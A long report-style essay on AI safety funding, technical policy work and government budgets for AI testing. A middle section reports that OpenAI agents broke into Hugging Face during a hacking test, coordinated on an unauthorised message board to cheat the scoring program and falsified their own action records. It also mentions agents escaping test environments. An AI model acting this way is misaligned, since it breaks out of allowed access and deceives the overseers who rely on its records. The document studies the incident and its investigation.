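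Transformer points out that Anthropic, unlike FTX, has a real product and real revenue. Kaufman adds that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that employees had made from shares they had earned honestly. A gift is therefore safe once the charity has sold the shares. A collapse would still endanger money that donors have only promised, and organisations that hire permanent staff before that money arrives.

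The link between share prices and donations could be useful. If AI advances quickly, the companies will probably be worth more and safety research will be more urgent, so donations would be largest when the field needed them most. If progress stalls, the field may need less. But share prices can also fall because interest rates rise or competitors cut their prices, and neither would make existing AI systems safer. A crash would also reduce the AI companies' budgets, and they might cut safety teams first.

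Recipients can partly protect themselves by selling donated shares at once, keeping a year's costs in reserve and seeking donors whose wealth doesn't depend on technology. Funders can help by making multi-year grants and paying them early. Epoch AI's three-year renewal gives it more security than three separate annual grants would, as long as the money doesn't depend on future share prices.

### The influence of donors from AI companies

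Some critics worry more about what the money will fund than about how much there is. People who made their fortunes at an AI company may sincerely believe that technical research alongside that company is the best way to reduce risk, and so may give little to groups that want governments to stop or slow its work. According to Transformer, it is reasonable to expect that organisations such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will receive little from sales of Anthropic stock.

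Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that in early 2026 he recommended steps that would make AI safer without delaying AI companies' work. This strategy is defensible if companies will build advanced AI anyway, but critics see it as the one that best suits an AI company.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. According to KSL, a spokesperson said the donors moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and didn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the AI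 companies. The transfer removes the simplest financial motive, but friendships, marriages and shared beliefs could still affect which proposals seem reasonable to a grantmaker. The refusal to fund PauseAI US is weak evidence either way, since Coefficient Giving rejects many applicants and could have other objections.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because it controls the company that many safety researchers study. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads its AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI and still worked there when the foundation appointed him. He may know the risks better than an outsider, but a researcher who planned to publish something very damaging about OpenAI would have good reason to look for money elsewhere.

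Several thousand Anthropic employees will make separate decisions about where to donate, and some of them may worry about the company more than its founders do. Individuals can also give to a controversial group without consulting a board. This variety would be lost if most of them gave to the same few pooled funds, which is the most convenient option for busy people.

Deciding whether to accept donations from AI companies' employees is hardest for groups that check those companies' safety claims. Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do this work. A reviewer that accepted only cash from them would own no Anthropic shares and could technically comply with the policy. But if employees supplied half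 its budget, it could still lose many of its donors by publishing a harsh report on Anthropic.

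## Technical policy work: what it involves and who pays for it

Technical policy work includes conducting outside reviews of AI companies, building hardware that can prove where a chip is, checking how a company trained a model, and writing technical standards. Governments often want a rule before anyone has built the tools to enforce it. Reuel and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. Policymakers took up the idea while it was still unclear whether existing watermarks would do what they wanted, or would keep working as AI improved.

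### Six tasks

Reuel and colleagues sort the work into assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and monitoring of the AI ecosystem.

Assessment means finding out what a system can do and what harm it might cause. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, and the research institute RAND won a joint grant for this work. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR would use the money to test whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents and to help companies and governments run such tests. RAND's work was mainly about misuse.

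Access means letting outsiders study a model or the data about its use. An auditor may need to use a model with its safety filters switched off, because the filters can hide what the model could do without them. The technical problem is to provide this access without exposing the model to theft or revealing users' conversations to strangers.

Verification means checking a company's claims independently. Suppose a company declares how it trained a model and has saved copies of the model at points that divide the training into 1,000 segments. An inspector picks 60 segments at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each one, and checks that the result matches the next copy. If the company faked 50 of the segments, the inspector has about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. But repeating 60 segments takes 6% of the original computing, or $6 million for a training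 run that cost $100 million. The method also can't reveal a second training run that the company never declared. Detecting one would require knowing what all the company's chips had been used for.

Security work protects models and chips from theft and tampering. A leading model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill hundreds of gigabytes. If a device limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes, which gives the company time to notice.

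Operationalisation means turning a legal or ethical requirement into something engineers can build or test. If a law requires "adequate safeguards" against helping people make biological weapons, someone has to decide what counts as adequate. A standard might give ten trained testers 40 hours each to try to get dangerous instructions out of the model, and fail the model if any of them succeeds. Choosing each of those numbers is a policy decision that also requires technical knowledge. Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab* records a $200,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to a group that develops standards and risk management methods.

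Monitoring means tracking the industry as a whole. Many proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Epoch AI says in *Support us* that it might estimate how many developers such a rule would cover, and point out that the threshold must rise over time to keep that number small.

The cost of these tasks varies widely. Epoch AI's $68 million renewal comes to about $23 million a year, more than 100 times the entire grant to AI Standards Lab.

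| Task | Who would use the result | Main costs | Who mostly pays now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Regulators, AI companies | Expert staff, computing, model access | Donors, governments and AI companies |
| Access | Auditors, academics | Secure systems, company staff time | AI companies, often through free use of their models |
| Verification | Export control officials, treaty inspectors | Hardware prototypes, attempts to break them | Donors |
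| Security | AI companies, governments | Engineers, hardware | AI companies, with some money from donors |
| Operationalisation | Regulators, standards bodies, courts | Staff who know both the law and the technology | Donors and governments |
| Monitoring | Legislators, regulators | Staff, data | Donors |

### Dedicated calls in 2025 and 2026

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* is the clearest example of a call for technical policy work alone. It was open until June 2025 and offered $2 million to $10 million in total for changes to AI chips, or to the software that runs on them, that make it easier to check how someone uses the chips.

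Longview particularly wanted a way to verify a chip's location. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer unless another machine answers in its place. The chip therefore has to sign its replies with a secret key, which the hardware must protect from the owner. An early prototype was still secure only if the computer's main processor could be trusted, and Longview wanted someone to remove that weakness.

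Longview also offered money for tamper-resistant cases, attempts to break the new devices, and workshops. The devices are meant for owners who would cheat only if they thought they would not be caught. Longview did not expect the hardware to stop a rival state that tampers openly.

The most ambitious item on the list was a new organisation to build a secure processor that could enforce many different rules on a chip. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* put the initial grant at $2 million to $10 million, with working devices in two to three years. The whole call had the same funding range, so one such organisation could have used all the money.

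Other calls include technical policy work within a broader scope. The grant-listing website Granted AI describes a Coefficient Giving call on AI governance with six subjects, one of which covers computing, evaluations and standards. Better measurement is one of the three aims of Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Applicants can request up to $1 million for a focused project or more for a larger one, according to Griffin's *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* (2026). The Foresight Institute's call for security technologies includes ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. Companies also offer support, such as the credits for its own model-training service that Thinking Machines Lab promises in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026).

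| Call | Money | Technical policy work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy, 2025 | $2–10 million in total | Verification and security hardware |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | No total | Computing, evaluations and standards |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $5 million or more per project | Measurement of risks |
| Foresight Institute | No total | Private auditing, secure computing |
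| Thinking Machines Lab, 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Measurement and forecasting of risks |

None of these calls funds only standards work. Longview's maximum of $10 million was less than 2% of the $566 million that Manifund counted for the whole field in 2025, although funders can also support verification without a dedicated call.

### The share of AI safety grants

No funder publishes a total for technical policy work, so its share has to be estimated from other figures. Manifund put Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants at $409 million, and Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building. That leaves about $58 million for AI policy and other catastrophic risks. If all of that went to AI policy and was split equally among the six subjects in the governance call, technical policy work would have received about $10 million,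 or 2% of the $409 million.

Technical policy work receives a much larger share under a broader definition that includes Epoch AI, which monitors the industry, and Redwood Research, where a staff member has investigated an incident at an AI company. Their latest awards, $68 million and more than $70 million, together equal about a quarter of the $527 million in Coefficient Giving grants that outsiders can identify for 2026. That share is too high for a strict count because both awards cover several years and Redwood spends much of its money on other research, but it also leaves out all smaller grants for technical policy work.

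Five grants from the same funder show why the estimates differ so much. One way to code a grant is to count it only if its main purpose is to help someone set or enforce rules. Another is to count the whole grant if the recipient does any of the six tasks.

| Recipient | Amount | Counted by purpose | Counted by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Lab | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Modulo Research | $408,255 | No | Yes |
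| Redwood Research, 2025 | $36.6 million | No | Yes |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | No | Yes |
| Resolution | $160 million | No | No |
| Share of the $265 million total | | 0.1% | 40% |

Modulo's grant pays for capability evaluations, which a regulator could use, but also for datasets and experiments on how people can supervise language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Modulo Research*. Epoch publishes data for everyone and does not lobby, but it works with government agencies and considers informing them an important part of its mission. Counting Epoch by purpose as well would raise the first share from 0.1% to 26%.

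The second method exaggerates the share because it counts a whole grant even if the recipient spends only a tenth of it on policy. Recipients could fix this by reporting how much staff time goes to each task. Until they do, the share could be anything from a few per cent to a quarter or more, and a low figure from one database is poor evidence that funders neglect policy work.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

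OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail what outside investigators need to study such an incident.

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under a contract with METR. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

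OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first the investigators had only about 285 of these records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The later set came from a broader search for every agent that had used the board. To check that little was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

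About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it. Some also found a way to falsify parts of their own records. The investigators found small trials of this in about 7% of the records, so even complete data from a company may not show exactly what its agents did.

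People could not read all this in six days, so the investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

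OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free. Staff cost much less than that. If three people worked on the case for the four weeks before publication, and each cost $300,000 a year, their time cost about $70,000. Even at twice that rate, the whole investigation would have cost little more than half a million dollars.

Money could have bought the computing that OpenAI provided free, but not OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI held the data, raised the investigators' usage limits tenfold between the first visit and the third, and removed a safety filter that had hindered the analysis. It also limited the investigation. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and they didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal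 that was important to the conclusions. METR acknowledges that it was aware, while drafting and editing, that other companies might be less willing to invite investigators in future.

OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. METR has asked for more access in future cases. It wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

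METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. If each took as much money and time to investigate as the attack on Hugging Face, investigating all of them would take about $21 million and ten years of one person's work. Most would probably be simpler, so the true cost should be lower. Funders could easily afford this in 2026. It looks harder to find several more people who can do the work and companies that will give them access.

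### How METR and Redwood are financed

METR relies mainly on donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Astralis, the UK's AI Security Institute, funds run by Longview, and many individuals. The list is incomplete and doesn't include Coefficient Giving, but it does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose 2026 round is partly Moskovitz's money. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

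METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, including for work other than investigations. A donor could end its reliance on this free use by paying for the models it uses, but METR would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

Redwood's funding is much more concentrated. EA Forum's *Redwood Research* reports that by July 2022 it had received over $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* (2026) reports another $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2023.

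METR led the Hugging Face investigation with its own donors' money. The $36,566,000 grant that Stan presents as the money behind the investigation came from Coefficient Giving's technical safety programme in November 2025, eight months before the incident. It contributed only indirectly, by helping to keep an expert, Greenblatt, employed and able to start at short notice. By November 2026 METR listed him among its own staff. His move gave METR an experienced investigator but didn't add anyone to the field.

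### Explanations for a gap

One of several reasons people give for why technical policy work might get too little money is that it falls between university research and policy institutes. Universities reward new results, and building a location service that works reliably in hundreds of data centres may produce few. Policy institutes can pay for a report about the service but rarely have hardware engineers. This explanation is plausible for verification hardware, and Longview planned an organisation with its own full-time engineers in response to the problem. The explanation is less convincing for evaluations, which researchers can publish like any other study. Even the catalogue by Reuel and colleagues was peer reviewed and has more than 30 authors, many at universities.

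Another explanation is the shortage of people with both technical and policy skills. Reuel and colleagues match their open problems to seven backgrounds, including cryptography, hardware engineering and statistics, so no single training programme could produce all the people needed. But many of the tasks don't require one person to have both skills. A chip engineer can build a location check without understanding the legislative process, provided that a colleague does. Longview offered to match applicants with collaborators for this reason. The shortage matters more in operationalisation, where the same person often has to judge what a law means and what a test can measure.

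Pay makes this shortage worse. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a 2025 post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the main limit on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers. She said fundraising limited hiring to some degree because AI companies were offering such high salaries. She was asking for donations, but her explanation is reasonable, since evaluators need many of the same skills as the people who build the models.

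Much security work has commercial buyers, although supporters of public funding also argue that technical policy work has none. AI companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that a thief could copy, and Longview noted that they were hiring hardware security specialists. Companies also build restrictions into hardware when it suits them. Apple controls which apps an iPhone will run, and Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips to keep them available for gamers.

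The argument is much stronger for verification. The owner of a chip has little reason to pay for proof of the chip's location until a government demands it, and a government may hesitate to demand something nobody sells. Donors can break this deadlock by paying for a working prototype. Governments could also pay for one, and Fist and colleagues want the United States to develop verification technology faster so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements about AI.

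METR also turns down some money to protect its independence. In 2025 it would still accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It no longer accepts donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. The stricter rule makes its reports more credible, but it prevents METR from benefiting directly when Anthropic's staff become free to give away their shares.

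An intermediary can solve part of this problem. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money for the UK's Alignment Project, and Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying its gift would not influence which projects were selected. A similar fund could pay for evaluations. It would protect evaluators best if companies had to contribute, because a company that can stop giving still has some influence over a fund that depends on its money.

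Evaluations still attract donors. METR has support from foundations, governments and wealthy individuals as well as the usual AI safety funders. A reader who replied to Barnes thought METR was probably not the best choice for small donors because it could raise money elsewhere, and cited the Audacious Project's grant. Redwood's funding has also grown quickly. The most visible groups may be unusual, and a new evaluator without METR's reputation could still struggle to raise money, but evaluation work as a whole does not seem neglected.

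The case that funding is too low is stronger for verification hardware and standards. Known funding for both is small, and there is good reason to expect little commercial demand for the hardware until governments create it. Even so, lack of money may no longer be the main obstacle. Muehlhauser said nobody had sent his organisation a good application to build technology for verifying agreements. On its page for would-be founders, Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and says AI has "critical, basic problems that no one owns".

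Money will take time to have an effect even if suitable founders apply. Longview allowed two to three years for a team to produce working devices. If a team starts in 2027, governments will have nothing to install until 2029 or 2030, and engineers will then need more time to attack the devices and fix their weaknesses.

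## Government budgets for AI testing and standards

Governments do some technical policy work themselves and also pay universities for research. Their budgets are good evidence of what legislators have agreed to fund.

Three public bodies matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took on its present task in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents about its budget still use the name CAISI. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI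 Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The British budget in the table comes from the research spending plans of the science department, DSIT. The American pay data come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which gives staff numbers only for NIST's AI programme as a whole. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* has the best available comparison for the size of the British institute. The European staff figure is the estimate in the September 2025 count of the field.

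| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus part of a loan | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's, 2026 | 82 full-time equivalents in NIST's whole AI programme, 2026 | About 50, 2025 |
| Main tasks | Tests models before release, advises governments, pays for research | Tests American and foreign models, tracks competition with China, supports secure use of American AI | Supervises developers of general-purpose models |
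| Pay | Civil service scales, with an allowance for technical staff | $143,913 to $169,279 for senior scientists, 2027 request | EU staff scales |
| Power to compel companies | None | None | Yes, including fines, since August 2026 |

Published comparisons of the budgets of Britain's AISI and America's CAISI disagree. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISI gets about an eighth of what AISI gets, while Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both can be right, depending on the year and how much of CAISI's loan is counted. At $1.34 to the pound, AISI's £60 million this year is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's $10 million. AISI's £66 million last year is about $88 million, or almost six times the $15 million that CAISI has if half of its $10 million loan is counted.

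The British budget is larger, but it fell by 9% in 2026/27, and DSIT plans to keep it at £60 million for four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last of those budgets will buy about 6% less than the first.

### From request to appropriation

In the United States, the president requests money for each agency, and Congress decides how much to appropriate for a fiscal year that starts in October. CAISI's predecessor received its first $10 million for fiscal 2024. The Biden administration requested several times as much for 2025, but Congress did not agree. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that funding was $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026.

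For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget to $831.9 million, according to NIST (2025). Congress rejected the cut and gave the agency $1.847 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* presents this funding as an investment in research on AI and other new fields, but over a third of it, $663 million, went to outside projects and buildings that members of Congress had picked. Gates and Szakal (2026) told the agency's advisers in *NIST Budget Update* that funding for NIST's own laboratories fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

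Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of it to CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less and still followed Congress's direction.

For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, the only programme increase in a request that would otherwise cut NIST deeply. Two months later, Gates and Szakal gave the new total as $28 million, apparently because they added to CAISI's share the $947,000 that the request sets aside for inflation in all of NIST's AI work.

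A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

| Amount a year | Where it comes from |
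|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriations for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 |
| $26 million | Estimate by the Institute for Progress for a "limited" CAISI |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | Estimate by the Institute for Progress for an "equipped" CAISI |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

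The House Science Committee, which approved Obernolte's bill, agreed to make CAISI assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. But sponsors withdrew both the $100 million amendment and another that would have let CAISI hire enough technical experts for its duties.

The House spending bill for 2027 gives NIST a total of $1.3 billion, but only $725 million for its laboratories. The laboratory funding is slightly less than the administration requested, even though that request already assumed large cuts to other research. If CAISI gets its full increase from the House amount, there will be less money for physicists and engineers elsewhere in NIST. In April, some House members requested full funding for NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In November, a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million.

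### What $16 million would buy

According to NIST, the proposed $16 million increase would create 34 positions, 31 for specialists and managers and three for support staff. Their salaries would total $4.9 million in a full year. The rest would mostly pay for benefits, research contracts, outside services, equipment and running costs.

With the increase, NIST expects to publish 8 reports on leading AI models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with 4 and 5 without it. Seven extra reports a year for $16 million is about $2.3 million and about five new employees per report. This overstates the cost of a report, because the same people would also study Chinese models and develop new tests.

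NIST wrote these targets in the spring, and in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. By August members of Congress were asking why. CAISI can still advise officials privately, which is valuable if they act on it. But outside researchers can't check an unpublished test or build on it, and customers and state regulators can't use it. As long as the ban lasts, extra money won't buy any of the reports that NIST proposes to measure success by.

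### NIST's staff and buildings

In 2025 NIST had 81 authorised positions for AI work but used only 67 full-time equivalents. It committed $38 million of the $51 million that Congress had given it for AI. To make up the shortfall, it planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

NIST left a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in a year when a new administration froze federal hiring, in January 2025, and changed CAISI's name and mission, in June. Agencies tend to leave money uncommitted when managers can't hire. The figures also cover all of NIST's AI work, so they don't show whether CAISI itself had money left over. Still, an appropriation can increase without any immediate increase in testing, and a critic could reasonably ask why NIST needs more.

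Authorised positions in NIST's main research account fell from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. The account had paid for only 2,218 full-time equivalents in 2025, so most of the 225 positions removed seem to have been vacant. Removing them makes it harder for NIST to grow again but did not by itself cause many layoffs.

NIST also needs money for its buildings. Its request would reduce the budget for upkeep and major repairs from $128 million to $88 million. Gates and Szakal assign $54 million of this to annual operating costs, leaving about $34 million for work such as replacing roofs, modernising lifts and waterproofing a physics laboratory. They also set aside $5.5 million for emergency repairs. AI testing depends less on the buildings' condition than precise physical measurement does. But a director with leaking laboratories will find it hard to move money to CAISI, even though 1% of the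 laboratory budget would nearly double CAISI's.

### Public research grants

Governments also pay for safety research outside their own agencies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports much of the country's university research in computing, and in 2023 it ran a programme on safe machine learning with Open Philanthropy. The president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by nearly 55% for 2027, while the House bill would cut it by 20%, to $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). COSSA lobbies for social scientists, and the president wants to abolish the NSF directorate that funds them.

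These cuts apply to science in general, and their effect on AI safety is uncertain. On the broadest definition, academic safety research was worth $64 million in 2023. If a fifth of that disappeared, the loss would be about $13 million, or 1% of the growth that Manifund expects in philanthropic grants between 2025 and 2026. Donors could easily replace the money, but it would be harder to replace the doctoral training that general science grants pay for, and employers already report a shortage of senior researchers.

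The administration has pledged $5 billion to help scientists use AI, although total federal research funding is expected to decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of these scientists may need to make AI systems more reliable as part of their work, but it would be wrong to count the $5 billion as safety funding.

British public funding has moved in the other direction, at least for AI. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, or £400 million a year, almost seven times AISI's budget. UKRI lists explainable AI among its subjects, so some of the money may go to work that safety researchers would recognise as safety research, but most will not.

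AISI's own grants, such as those of the Alignment Project, are smaller and more directly related to AI safety research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes another AISI programme, which offers £5 million in total and up to £200,000 per project. That would pay for at least 25 projects, each employing one or two researchers for a year.

### New duties and the people to carry them out

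Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order changes. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros will hire experts to challenge the evidence, so the AI Office needs tests that will stand up in court and people who can run them.

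American states are also creating demand for AI auditors. Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. California is setting up a register of AI auditors, which will help companies find auditors but won't train new ones.

By a rough calculation, the country might need about nine full-time auditors for the Illinois audits. This assumes that the law covers ten developers, that each audit takes five people eight weeks, and that an auditor works 44 weeks a year. The ten audits would then take 400 weeks of work. Each would take a little over three times the work that went into the Hugging Face investigation, which seems modest for a whole company. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the full cost of a government specialist, with benefits and overheads, at about $350,000 a year, so nine auditors would cost around $3.2 million.

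Those nine people could check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, but they could not also run a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. NIST's plan implies about five employees for each extra report a year, so ten such reports would take about 50 people and cost about $17 million. Covering twenty developers instead of ten would double the staff needed, from 9–50 people to 18–100.

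Deadlines could make the shortage worse for part of the year. If all ten companies wanted even the simpler audit in the same three months, they would need about 31 auditors at once, most of whom would have to find other work for the remaining nine months. Illinois could avoid this by giving companies different deadlines.

None of these sums is large compared with AI companies' budgets, or even with philanthropic grants. But 50 experienced evaluators would equal more than half of the 82 full-time-equivalent staff in NIST's entire AI programme, and they would probably come from the nonprofits, companies and government bodies that already compete for them.

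### The case for larger budgets

IFP makes the most detailed case that governments spend too little. It estimated the cost of each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI. Developing evaluations and standards would take $24.6 million a year, monitoring AI and running the evaluations $13.7 million, and work with industry and foreign governments $10.2 million. Bringing experts into government would take another $3.5 million. Computing, contracts, managers and support staff would raise the total to $84 million.

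IFP thinks that with $26 million, CAISI could run basic tests and write basic standards but would have to skip many secondary tasks. The president's $27 million request is close to that minimum. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which are much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks on their own than earlier models. Weeks after Mythos was released, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it.

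The $84 million estimate depends on IFP's guesses about staffing. IFP consulted leading evaluation organisations, some of which might win contracts from a better-funded CAISI. It also assumed that a finished test can run for many years without a major update. That seems optimistic, because old tests keep becoming too easy as models improve, so the true cost could be higher. On the other hand, some of the tasks the estimate covers, such as organising hackathons, matter less to safety than testing whether a model can help with a biological attack.

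IFP estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it gave it the same share of its budget as the UK does. That looks too high. British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending about $7 trillion, so the same share would be roughly $350 million. IFP may have counted only part of British spending. Even $350 million would be more than twenty times what CAISI gets now, which still supports IFP's conclusion.

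One reason for the United States to spend less than that is that it can use British results. AISI already tests American companies' models before release, and the two institutes have agreed to share research. A second test of the same model for the same ability adds less than the first. But an American agency can draw on classified information about weapons and foreign AI projects that it may not share even with allies. And if each country waits for another to do the testing, they will all do too little.

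### Whether companies should pay

AI companies could pay these costs instead of taxpayers. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines, and the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act. The four AI companies that spend the most plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, and a charge of 12 cents on every $1,000 of it would cover all of IFP's $84 million.

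This is a good argument against using income tax for routine tests, but not against a larger public budget. Someone in government would still need to decide what to test, collect the fee and judge the results. Fees are also poorly suited to funding work that isn't about one paying company, such as studying Chinese models that anyone can download. And an agency that depends on fees may be reluctant to upset the companies that pay them, unless the law fixes the amount.

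OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company might want this because it takes the risks seriously or because it would rather be tested by one federal agency than audited by fifty states, and neither reason makes the request wrong.

### Whether private auditors can do it

Private auditors could do much of the testing once laws like the one in Illinois create paying customers. They can offer higher salaries than a government and grow faster. IFP partly accepts this argument. It allots few staff to general capability tests because companies already do these well, but it wants CAISI to check some of them.

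An auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits chooses and pays it, since a harsh auditor may lose the contract. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a law requiring companies to hire auditors would not help it grow. A government could solve both problems by collecting the fee and assigning the auditor itself. It would also have to write the standard for auditors to apply, because two auditors could otherwise test the same model by different methods and reach opposite conclusions. Tests that draw on secret knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons will have to stay largely inside government.

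More private auditing therefore increases the need for some public staff, particularly those who write standards and check auditors' work, and reduces the need for others.

### Whether agencies can hire

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that experts who could test AI models would easily make more money in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for limited "tours of duty", which he said takes resources.

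Pay is an obstacle to hiring at NIST, mainly because of federal pay rules. Raising the salaries of all 31 specialists and managers in NIST's request to $300,000 would cost only about $4.6 million a year before benefits. IFP notes that NIST can use special hiring powers to exceed normal pay limits for some senior scientists. A Senate bill from February 2026 would widen the government's authority to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Without such powers, more funding would mostly go to equipment and contracts.

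Governments can hire AI experts without matching company salaries. Neither AISI nor CAISI can match them, but AISI has more than three times as many staff. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment. In April 2026 CAISI also recruited Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, but the White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned a few months later, and CAISI has had no permanent director since. Few experts will give up a large salary for a job that may end within a week, and a bigger budget wouldn't make the job more secure.

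Transformer argues that CAISI lacks authority and influence as well as money. Officials and companies can ignore its tests, and it was only marginally involved when the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models. AISI cannot compel companies either, but other parts of the British government use its work, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited AISI with finding several weaknesses in recent models but have not credited CAISI with finding any.

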